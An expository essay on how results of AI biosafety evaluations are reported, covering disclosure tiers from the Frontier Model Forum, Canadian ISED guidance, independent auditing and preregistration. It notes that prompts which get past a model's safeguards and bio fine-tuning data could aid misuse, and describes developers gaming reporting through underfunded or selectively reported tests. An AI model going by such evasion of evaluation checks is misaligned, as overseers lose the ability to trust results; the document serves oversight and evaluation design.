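Some details could help an attacker, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about biological tests by who should see it.

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, scaffolding and fine-tuning |
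| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions |

The second tier contains much of what a reader needs to tell a weak model from a weak test. The Forum acknowledges that many experts want elicitation details in the first tier, but it found too little agreement to put them there. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or general principles such as tool use. Reporting hours helps, but 240 hours spent on an unsuitable scaffold may achieve less than 20 on a good one.

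The hazard also varies within the second tier. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or the data used to fine-tune the model on biological threats, could directly help someone misuse it. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from learning that evaluators used 20 million tokens and ten attempts. Developers could publish these quantities and keep the prompts and data private.

Some experts cited by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks an ability. This makes sense because a model's failure on a test is informative only if the test was good. The Forum also expects developers to withhold more when a model has crossed a threshold. If developers always did this, outsiders could take missing details as a sign of an alarming result. Publishing the same basic quantities after every test would avoid this.

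*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also distinguishes between sharing with the public, with trusted bodies and with the developer, but makes openness the default. Under the guidance, evaluators should disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the result's limits and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every test.

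Another reason for secrecy, according to the Canadian guidance, is that later models may train on published questions and score well from memory. Evaluators can keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. A much higher score on the public set would suggest memorisation, provided that both sets are equally hard.

Developers may also regard a scaffold or a fine-tuning method as a trade secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details of any kind to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the public report that the work was adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes that outside auditors have secure access to non-public information and use it to verify developers' safety claims.

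The value of an outside endorsement depends on the reviewer's access and independence. METR's review of the gpt-oss tests, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before publication. An endorsement also doesn't make results comparable. If an auditor says only that elicitation was adequate for two models, readers can't tell whether one got ten times as many tokens as the other. The public report should therefore include the main quantities even when an auditor has seen everything else.

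A developer can also satisfy a reporting standard without running a good test. It could run a test on a tiny budget and still fill in every line of the template, or run five tests and describe only the two most reassuring ones. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage such gaming, and favours templates that allow for differences between tests.

Registering the plan in advance makes selective reporting harder. STREAM asks developers whether, before seeing the results, they told the public or a credible outside party which scores would change their conclusion. For a threshold decision, the plan should also list every test, its token budget and its number of attempts. Anyone who has the plan can then compare it with the published report and ask why a test is missing or why its token budget is smaller than planned.
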